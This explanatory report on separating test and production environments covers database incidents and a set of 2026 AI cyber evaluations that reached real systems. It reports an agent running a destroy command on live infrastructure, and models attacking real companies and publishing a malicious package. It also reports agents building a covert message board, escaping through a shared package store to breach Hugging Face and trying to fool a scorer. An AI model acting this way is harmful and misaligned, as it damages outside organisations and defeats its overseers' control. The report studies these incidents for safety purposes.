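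On April 5, 2017, an automated test at the hosting company DigitalOcean deleted the company's main production database. DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017) attributes the deletion to an engineer's configuration error, which had left the test using production credentials. Both tool separation and authority separation were missing, since the test could connect to the live database and log in to it.

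Staff found the deletion within three minutes of noticing the problem and began recovery seven minutes later, from a time-delayed replica. Such a replica applies each change some time after the original does, which gives staff a chance to stop it before it copies a deletion. They lost no data, and copying the database back took up nearly all of the outage. During that time, customers could not create or manage servers, but their existing servers kept running. The damage therefore stopped at a boundary inside production, between the system that manages customers' servers and the servers themselves.

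In 2018, staff at Travis CI, a company that runs automated tests for software developers, connected to the wrong database and emptied production tables. Steve Jones, a database administrator outside the company, reports in his Voice of the DBA column *The Right Connection* (2018) that this caused an outage, but he gives no other details, such as the recovery time. The case is therefore weak evidence about the size of the damage, but it is another example of a wrong connection reaching live data.

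Jones had made a similar mistake himself when he ran a delete command on a production table without specifying which rows to delete. He rebuilt the table in minutes because he had a copy elsewhere. He had also tried colouring the windows for each environment differently, but he stopped noticing colours he saw all day. In a reply to a reader, he called sending changes through a release pipeline the best solution he knew of.

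Even practising recovery can damage production if the practice environment isn't separate enough. In March 2019, University of Cambridge staff were testing disaster recovery for the university's own installation of GitLab, a program for storing and managing code, when they restored an old backup over the live service instead of the test copy. The first notice to users, the University of Cambridge's *Data loss incident* (2019), said that the whole day's data was lost and that no later backup existed. Staff did find a later backup, but not until about an hour after the mistake, according to the University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019). By then the live database had changed since the restore, so they could not simply replace it with that backup. They finished resolving the incident on April 1.

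### How a staging copy rescued GitLab.com

On January 31, 2017, GitLab lost most of the database behind GitLab.com, its public service. The mistake happened entirely inside production. An engineer repairing a standby database server needed to wipe its data directory first, but ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, after it had removed about 300 gigabytes.

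GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how several backups turned out to be missing. The standby server had no data because engineers had wiped it during the repair. The folder for daily backups was empty because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error each time. The receiving mail server rejected the emails warning of these errors. GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.

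GitLab restored the service from a copy of production it had made for staging. An automatic job made such a copy once a day, but on the afternoon of the accident an engineer had made an extra one to get fresher data for a load test. Without that extra copy, which was about six hours old, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. Even with it, GitLab estimated that it lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Users' code was safe because GitLab stored it outside the database.

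Two features of staging made recovery harder. GitLab had put staging on cheap, slow disks, so copying the data back took about 18 hours. It had also removed all webhooks from the staging database so that tests could not trigger them by accident. Webhooks are automatic messages that notify outside systems of events in a project. Removing them was sensible tool separation, but engineers then had to retrieve them from the original snapshot.

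The GitLab case supports keeping a copy of production data where a mistaken command can't reach it, but it is weaker evidence for using staging as that copy. The staging database could replace production only because it held real, unmasked customer data, which created a privacy risk. If the company had masked the names and email addresses, it could not have restored customers' accounts from staging. A working backup would have been newer, or at least easier to restore, and fewer people would have needed access to it.

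GitLab said afterwards that it would focus on improving recovery and making it obvious which server an engineer was using, instead of blocking particular commands. Blocking one command would not protect against a failed disk or other ways of losing data. GitLab also had production incidents after changes had passed their tests in staging (abrandl, 2021, *Database Testing*), so it would have needed good recovery even with perfect separation.

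### DataTalks.Club and the shared infrastructure

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses for people who work with data, lost its production database on February 26, 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was moving a second website to AWS with Claude Code. He used Terraform, which builds and removes cloud systems from a written description and records the systems it manages in a state file.

Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two apart, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, according to Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The deletion then took four steps:

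- Grigorev had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing systems and began building them all again. He noticed the long list and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
- He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
- While it worked, he copied the Terraform files over from his old computer, including the old state file. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. He didn't notice.
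- The agent decided that Terraform's "destroy" command would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. The command removed everything the state file listed, including the live database, the network and the servers.

The command would have been a reasonable way to clean up if the state file had listed only duplicates. It also deleted the database's automatic snapshots, but AWS support staff found one that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it.

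Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for letting an agent run destructive commands, relying on backups he had never fully tested, and leaving the database too easy to delete. Any of these could be called the root cause, and the choice depends partly on which remedy the writer has in mind. A separate setup might have prevented the loss, but not if the agent had still loaded the wrong state file and had permission to act on it. A separate AWS account, with credentials that worked only there, would have been a stronger barrier.

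The summary of Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, prioritizes access boundaries over trying to block every dangerous command. Rootly sells incident management software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Grigorev's own changes mostly concerned recovery and human review. Agents no longer run his Terraform commands, and he keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a query to check that it works, and keeps it ready as a replacement. When he wrote about the incident, he was still considering separate accounts for development and production.

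| Incident | What exposed the live data | What staff restored from | Time to restore | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2010 | Test settings that pointed at production | The latest backup | Hours for most tables, days for one | Possibly some changes since the backup |
| DigitalOcean, 2017 | Production credentials in an automated test | A time-delayed replica | 4 hours 56 minutes | Nothing |
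| GitLab, 2017 | A command run on the main server instead of the standby | A copy made for staging | About 18 hours | About six hours of changes |
| Grigorev, 2026 | One infrastructure setup for two websites | A snapshot that AWS still held | About 24 hours | Nothing |

In all four incidents, the surviving copy was one the mistaken command had not reached. Separating live data from its backups therefore limited the loss after other protections had failed, as it did at Replit and PocketOS. But the published cases may make this separation look more reliable than it is. A small company that loses its only copy may close without writing a postmortem, and an operator that recovers its data has more reason to publish.

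### LastPass as a test in two stages

Restoring a backup does not help customers whose data someone has already copied. Separation did not prevent this kind of harm in the 2022 breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords in encrypted "vaults". The intruder first entered a development environment that held no customer data, then used one employee's access to get what they still needed to reach customer records.

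On August 11, 2022, an automated alert revealed the first stage of the attack. An attacker had taken over a developer's laptop and used it to enter the development environment. Toubba (2023), the company's chief executive, says in *03-01-2023* that the attacker took 14 of 200 source code collections, along with internal documents, but no customer or vault data, because that environment held none. Keeping this data out of the development environment therefore protected it in this stage.

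Authority separation was less complete. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the stolen code contained some company credentials in plain text and others in encrypted form. One of the encrypted credentials was a key to the backups of the production database. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), an attacker needed three things to copy the backups and read their contents:

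- the storage key, which the attacker now had in encrypted form
- a second key to decrypt the storage key, which four senior employees kept in their work vaults
- an access key for the company's storage at AWS, which was not in the stolen code

LastPass replaced the plain-text credentials and, between August 16 and 18, the AWS access keys. It believed the storage key was still safe because the second key was elsewhere.

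The second stage had already begun on August 12, when an attacker used an unrelated media program to break into the home computer of one of the four employees, an engineer, and captured the master password as the engineer typed it. The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, so the same password opened both. The attacker used it to open the work vault, which contained the two missing keys, and exported the vault's contents on August 20, after LastPass had replaced the AWS keys. By September 22, the attacker had copied the backup database. The first alert from this stage came on October 15, more than three weeks later. The ICO has no evidence confirming that the same attacker carried out both stages.

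The breach exposed personal data of 1,631,410 customers in the UK, and the ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283. The passwords in customers' vaults remained encrypted with keys that LastPass did not have, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read them. Encryption, the last boundary, limited the damage, although the website addresses saved in the vaults were readable.

Toubba writes that there was no unauthorised access to production systems and describes the backup storage as a non-production environment. But the backups contained real customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers, so the harm to those customers was much the same as if the attacker had read the original records. A company that draws its boundary around the systems it calls "production" can leave equally sensitive data outside it.

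The first stage is a rare visible case of data separation limiting damage. If the development environment had held customer records, the attacker could have taken them in August without any keys. The public knows what that environment contained largely because the second stage led to a full investigation. The first incident might have remained a minor story about stolen code if LastPass had replaced the stolen storage key in time, or if the engineer had opened the work vault only on a company computer.

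The engineer whose access connected the two environments had a legitimate need for it, since somebody has to be able to restore backups, and only four people had this access. The weakness was that the engineer could use it from a home computer that LastPass did not manage. Companies can separate their machines and credentials carefully and still have one employee whose password is enough to get from one environment to the other.

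### Google's estimate for Zero Touch Prod

Google has tried to estimate how many outages a set of restrictions called Zero Touch Prod would prevent. The project allows a change to production only if automation makes it, software checks it first, or somebody uses an emergency override that leaves a record. Czapiński and Wolafka, two Google engineers, gave an example in a conference talk about the project. An engineer wants to shut down a service in a cluster, or group of machines, that has no user traffic, but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts down a live service instead.

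Under Zero Touch Prod, an engineer sends a command to a program called a safe proxy. The proxy records the request, checks whether the engineer may take this action and, for a sensitive command, waits for a second person to approve it. It then passes the command on and returns the result. Except in an emergency, the target machines reject administrative commands that arrive by any other route. According to Google, the proxy forwards each person's identity instead of running requests under its own, which reduces the risk of it becoming a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its own permissions on someone else's behalf.

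Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, explain why such restrictions matter more as a company grows. They assume that a service has 14 engineers who could damage it and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one outage among n engineers is

1 − 0.999^n

which is about 1.4% for 14 engineers and about 75% for the 1,400 engineers of 100 services. The 0.1% is an assumption, so this is an argument about scale, not a measurement.

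To estimate the benefit, they set criteria for which outages were in scope, classified a sample of postmortems against those criteria, and extrapolated the result to all of Google's postmortems. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of in-scope outages, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it.

It isn't entirely clear which outages the 13% is a share of. The slides refer to outages "in scope", while Google's later account refers to "Google-evaluated outages". If the engineers first set aside outages that no such restriction could affect, the share of all Google's outages would be below 13%. The figure also combines outages that such restrictions would have prevented with those they would only have made shorter or smaller.

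The slides don't give the sample size. If it was 200 postmortems, chance alone could have moved the result between about 8% and 18%. Judgement is probably a larger source of uncertainty, because someone had to read each postmortem and decide what a control that did not yet exist would have done. It would help to know how often two people, reading separately, reached the same decision.

Google's 13% estimate only partly answers the question about test environments. Zero Touch Prod restricts what people and programs can do to production, including through second approvals and limits on how fast a change can spread. Google presumably already had separate test environments, so 13% would be the gain from adding these restrictions to them. The gain could be larger at a company where test scripts can still log in to production, but Google's figures don't show whether it would be.

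Google also acknowledges that a proxy has drawbacks. It needs maintenance, and engineers can't use it if it or something it depends on fails. Someone can misconfigure its permissions, an attacker may try to take it over, and an engineer in a hurry may want to bypass it. The emergency override deals with some of these problems but creates another route into production, so Google records its use.

### Surveys and incident collections from the AI period

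DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who develop and run software. Google sells AI coding tools and cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in the results, though some are unfavourable to AI. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. The survey ran in June and July 2025 (Google, 2025), around the time of the Replit deletion.

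The survey linked AI adoption with greater instability, which in DORA's work roughly means that more changes fail or need repair after release. It also linked AI adoption with delivering more software, a reversal from the year before (RedMonk, 2025). Both findings are correlations between survey answers, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also accept more risk. The instability finding also doesn't distinguish an agent that deletes a live table from an ordinary fault in new code.

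DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier of the strengths of high-performing organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. If they are right, an agent would do more harm at a company that already keeps production passwords in its test files. The DataTalks.Club case fits this view, but the same effect would make separation harder to evaluate, because companies with good boundaries are likely to be well run in other ways too. Researchers could usefully ask teams whether their test credentials work in production, then compare how often testing mistakes affected live systems in each group.

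Collections of AI incidents are especially likely to miss the cases where separation worked. Nearly all the failures without an adversary in the registry by Kumar and colleagues caused real harm, but this is unlikely to be true of such failures in general. Usually nobody reports it when an agent deletes a disposable database, so the registry contains mostly cases where containment failed or never existed. To learn how often separation works, companies would have to record the harmless cases too, including each time production rejected a test credential.

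### Counts, cases and engineering argument

Very few claims about separation are based on counts. Google's 13% figure is, although engineers had to judge each outage in hindsight. Kaya and colleagues directly counted how often databases refused a guessed identity, but in a laboratory. No public count shows how much a separate test environment reduces the damage a company suffers.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The incidents at GitHub and DigitalOcean show that an automated test can destroy a live database if it can connect and log in. GitLab and DataTalks.Club are good evidence that a copy that a mistaken command cannot reach can limit the loss, and LastPass is good evidence that one employee's access can undo a separation that had held against an intruder. Most of the accounts come from operators explaining their own failures. The ICO's findings on LastPass are an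 exception because the regulator reached them after its own investigation, although the company supplied much of the evidence.

The general claim that separation limits damage rests mainly on an engineering argument. A command can't delete a database that it can't reach, directly or through another program, and this is true no matter how few companies publish their successes. The argument is strong when a boundary is complete. But a company can't use it to predict how often its own boundary will have a gap, such as a production key in a test file, or to decide whether closing one more gap is worth the cost. Grigorev saved at most $10 a month by leaving one open.

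## AI evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the test, whereas most of the mistakes described so far hurt the company that made them. The models were doing capture-the-flag evaluations or similar exercises. In a capture-the-flag evaluation, a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text called the flag. The evaluators had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in released products, to measure everything the models could do.

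A model instructed to attack can do serious harm if it reaches a live system, so these evaluations depend heavily on their boundaries. At Anthropic, an internet connection was open by mistake. At OpenAI, agents defeated the controls that kept them off the internet. AISI, the UK government's testing body, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Only the OpenAI case shows how a working boundary performs against agents that try to get past it, although people have described all three cases as escapes.

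### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed its case on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 evaluation runs, the company found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

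All six runs used environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines could reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither company noticed. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

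In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was given the same scenario. The model had trouble reaching its practice target, a fictional company, and attacked a real company whose website had the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry and used credentials it collected that way to enter a security company's systems. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 machines. In the remaining run, an internal research model that couldn't reach its practice target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application.

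Anthropic ran these evaluations on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. That separation protected Anthropic but not the three outside organisations. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, identified the incidents the next day and sent notices on July 27. The two organisations it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found runs with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that these included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the total to four incidents in seven runs, all in environments that Irregular had built. In the same report, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked.

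Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones.

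### Why 6 in 141,006 is not an escape rate

Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. An escape rate would divide the number of runs that got out by the number that had a way out. Anthropic chose these runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but the total doesn't separate runs that had a working connection from those that didn't. If only 600 had one, the escape rate would be 1%, and the other 140,406 runs would provide no evidence of what a model does when it finds an open connection.

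Six is also a poor count of the runs that reached real systems. It includes only break-ins, so it leaves out any run in which a model opened a real web page and then returned to its task. The search that produced it missed at least one incident. Four of the six runs repeated one scenario with the same model, so they are closer to one incident than to four independent ones.

The ratio depends heavily on what Anthropic chose to count. In September it was seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The July rate was about 2,900 times higher. The rate fell because Anthropic added hundreds of millions of other transcripts and found only one more bad run, not because the environments had become that much safer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations", which also depends on what Irregular chose to count.

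A more useful figure would cover only runs with an open internet connection, and would report separately the runs in which the model couldn't reach its practice target. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after failing to reach theirs. A model that can finish its task inside the test environment has less reason to go outside it, so the rate could be much higher when the target is unreachable.

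### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure, roughly, is when the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. Anthropic reasoned that the instructions had falsely ruled out internet access, and that realistic details didn't show a target was real because practice systems often include them. The models also kept working on the flag they had been told to find and pursued no goals of their own.

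The argument relied on the models' written reasoning, where they usually called their surroundings a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to draw strong conclusions from this reasoning about what Claude believed. After more analysis, it identified two problems in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

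The best evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed the outputs from Mythos 5's run, one at a time and without context, to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the model's bias against recognising evidence as real, because the copies had not seen the instruction that everything was a simulation, which would have given a model that trusted it some reason to doubt what it saw.

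Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping the context. Anthropic restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and strengthened the evidence that the network was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it continued to act outside the practice environment stayed at about 45%. In these restarts, suspecting that the target might be real had little effect on the model's actions.

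Telling the model plainly that the address was on the public internet had more effect. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore have little influence by the end.

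The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real. But the model continued the attack in most restarts, so its stopping may have been luck.

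The open connection and the models' behaviour can both explain the incidents. The connection gave the models access to real systems, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. The models' behaviour explains why they kept attacking despite signs that the targets were real, which newer models still sometimes did in a simulated replication. The connection matters more for containment, because closing it blocks access to real systems whatever a model concludes about its surroundings. The false instruction made the open connection more dangerous by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

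Anthropic drew these conclusions about its own models, partly by using other models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information.

### Irregular and the other laboratories

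ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) traces incidents at three Irregular customers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, to the firm's environments. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and that OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident. This OpenAI case is separate from the one at Hugging Face. The evidence about Google is weaker. A second-hand news item on the jobs site Simplify lists Google with the other three and says that Irregular's chief technology officer, Omer Nevo, blamed a shared flaw in one evaluation scenario.

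Irregular's own account focuses on that scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked that nobody was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses of its practice target, and in the vast majority of runs it kept to those addresses. In "a handful" of runs, models from several customers attacked the real website instead. This usually happened late in the run, often after hundreds of steps, which made it harder to notice.

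Irregular describes all the public disclosures as one underlying issue that came from a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July report, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. The name of a fictional company can explain the attack by Opus 4.7, but not the malicious package or the search through 9,000 targets. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The Record also notes that Irregular gave no total number of incidents.

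The account is also unclear about the internet connection. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available", but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers have it. Irregular plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, which fits Anthropic's description of a misunderstanding. In these accounts, neither company explains what it thought the other had arranged.

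The incidents reported by several laboratories are better seen as a common-cause failure than as independent evidence that AI models tend to break out of tests, because the laboratories used the same supplier, Irregular. A laboratory that had carefully isolated its own test machines would still have been exposed when it sent a model to Irregular. The incidents do show that models from different developers would attack a real website under similar conditions. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily break into it.

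### The shared package store at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls in their test environment. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes tests with ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each run had its own container and no direct internet access. Agents could install software from an internal package store, which fetched packages from outside.

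The containers were separate, but every run connected to the same store. Many runs also used the same credential for it. Agents could both read and write files in the store, so a file left there by one agent was available to agents in other runs.

Agents began using the store in this way in the spring, during training. On May 12, one agent needed a file that was missing from its task and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential already gave the agents permission to do this. By May 26, partly using information from the board, agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

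OpenAI's report gives the following sequence after that:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced it to the evaluation and the message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4 and 5 | Heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. Staff found the administrator-level intrusion, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
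| July 6 | A rebuilt store went into service, without the shared credential for new runs and with the known flaws blocked |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems started a new investigation |
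| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident, stopped the evaluation and cut off network access |

Containment came 23 days after the June alert and 13 days after the restart. Staff who responded on June 27 had already identified the message board and the use of the store to reach other systems. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as flaws in the store's software, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

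The repairs left the shared package store in place. Removing the shared credential did not separate the runs, because agents found a new way to leave messages that required only the permissions for installing packages. They also found another previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. Giving each run its own read-only set of packages would have prevented this way of passing messages. If that set had also been complete before the run, the store would not have had to fetch anything from outside.

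On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the store, a shared service that had permission to make outside connections.

Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems by using credentials that other people had exposed online and flaws in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 production machines, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity inside OpenAI, not this intrusion, triggered the alert of July 19. In another case of material from one run helping agents in a later one, agents running a different model had found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control.

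Information can also pass between runs through training. OpenAI was training the internal research model behind most of the attack while the first message board existed and agents could reach the internet through the store. The company found that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents, which probably made the model more likely to think of a message board in July. A model keeps what it has learned from using old notes even after the store is emptied.

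### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved.

Some of these tasks may have been impossible because the weakness the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. An agent that can't succeed by the intended method and doesn't give up will eventually try others. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they spent more effort on reasoning, so unsolved tasks may have contributed partly by keeping agents working longer. The comparison can't separate these effects, but it suggests that a faulty task makes an agent more likely to try to get past a boundary, much as a missing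 substitute service can lead an ordinary agent to look for a live one.

OpenAI invited outside researchers Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

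OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority were on the board. But Wijk and colleagues report that of 533 agents active there during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. In the Anthropic runs, by contrast, the instructions had given the models a reason to think that every target was simulated.

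The two reports disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the flags for their tasks, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included such a check.

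The outside investigation had considerable limits:

- The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits.
- OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from July 7 or later.
- A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data.
- The researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", because more than a thousand very long transcripts were too much to read.
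- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the researchers say that it removed nothing important without their noting it.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers also write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions. Their work is good evidence that the attack was large and that agents coordinated it. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI investigated and responded, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes only from OpenAI.

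### Internet access by design at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise that compared two practice networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the results would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out of them.

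In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

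Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. The rate was nine in 43, or 21%, for Mythos 5 and one in 35, or 3%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are easier to interpret than Anthropic's because every run had internet access. They still don't give a general rate of misbehaviour, because they come from one exercise and one agent was responsible for much of the activity.

Earlier runs also influenced later ones. An agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The virtual machines could not prevent this, and resetting AISI's own storage between runs would not have removed the messages, because they were on a public website.

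Faulty tasks may have contributed, as at OpenAI. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think that it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI writes that it had once considered this risk acceptable and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

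Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately from the July incidents because AISI had deliberately provided the internet access. AISI also says that no model escaped its sandbox. The case is therefore poor evidence that sandboxes fail, but it suggests that they protect only what their designers put beyond the agent's reach. This sandbox was designed to protect AISI's systems but not the rest of the internet.

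AISI published its findings on August 4. Another testing body disclosed further cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In late August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This result is reassuring but provisional, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

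### Who was protected and who noticed

In all three cases, organisations outside the test had less protection than the evaluator's own production systems would normally have. A company can make its own production systems refuse every test credential, but it can't do that for other organisations' systems. Claude models got into outside systems through weak passwords and other openings, and OpenAI's agents used credentials that strangers had left exposed. Once an agent could reach the internet, authority separation at the evaluator did not protect those organisations, which had only their own defences.

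| Evaluator | Internet access | First known intrusion or attempt in the main cases | When the evaluator identified it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | January 2026 | July 24 for three incidents, August for the earliest | A search after OpenAI's disclosure, then the collection of transcripts for METR |
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | July 11, at Hugging Face | July 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then credentials that matched |
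| AISI | Allowed | July 25 | July 28 | An alert about data leaving a test system |

AISI was the quickest to notice a problem, although it had given its agents the most freedom. Its security team saw data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and within about an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. However, the team's general monitoring, which was not designed for the evaluation, detected this only after agents had been approaching real people for up to three days.

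In OpenAI's case, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack first. It had already disclosed the incident and replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them on July 20. Those credentials helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same attack.

Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months, probably in part because its staff thought the environments had no internet connection and so had little reason to look for internet traffic. Anthropic says that carefully checking every possible internet path before the evaluations, and monitoring the evaluations as they ran, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

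## What a separated test does not show about production

Anthropic's tests before release did not show that its models would behave as badly as they did in these incidents. Anthropic later noted that it had never run a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Every test leaves out some production conditions, and separated tests tend to leave out more because they replace real things with substitutes.

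These substitutions, such as a fake payment service that replies faster than the real one, create four gaps between a test and production.

| Gap | A choice that makes the test safer or cheaper | What the test can then miss |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Staging has its own servers and settings | A live server with an old program or a wrong setting |
| Scale | A few machines and light traffic stand in for the whole system | Faults that appear only under heavy load, or when many machines work together |
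| Data | Masked or invented records replace real ones | Failures on values that nobody thought to include |
| Awareness | An AI model works in a simulated setting | Behaviour that depends on whether the model takes its surroundings to be real |

Differences in configuration, scale and data between test and production matter for any software, but awareness of being tested matters only for a system that can detect the test and behave differently because of it.

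### Knight Capital's eighth server

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers had different software from the others. The main account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

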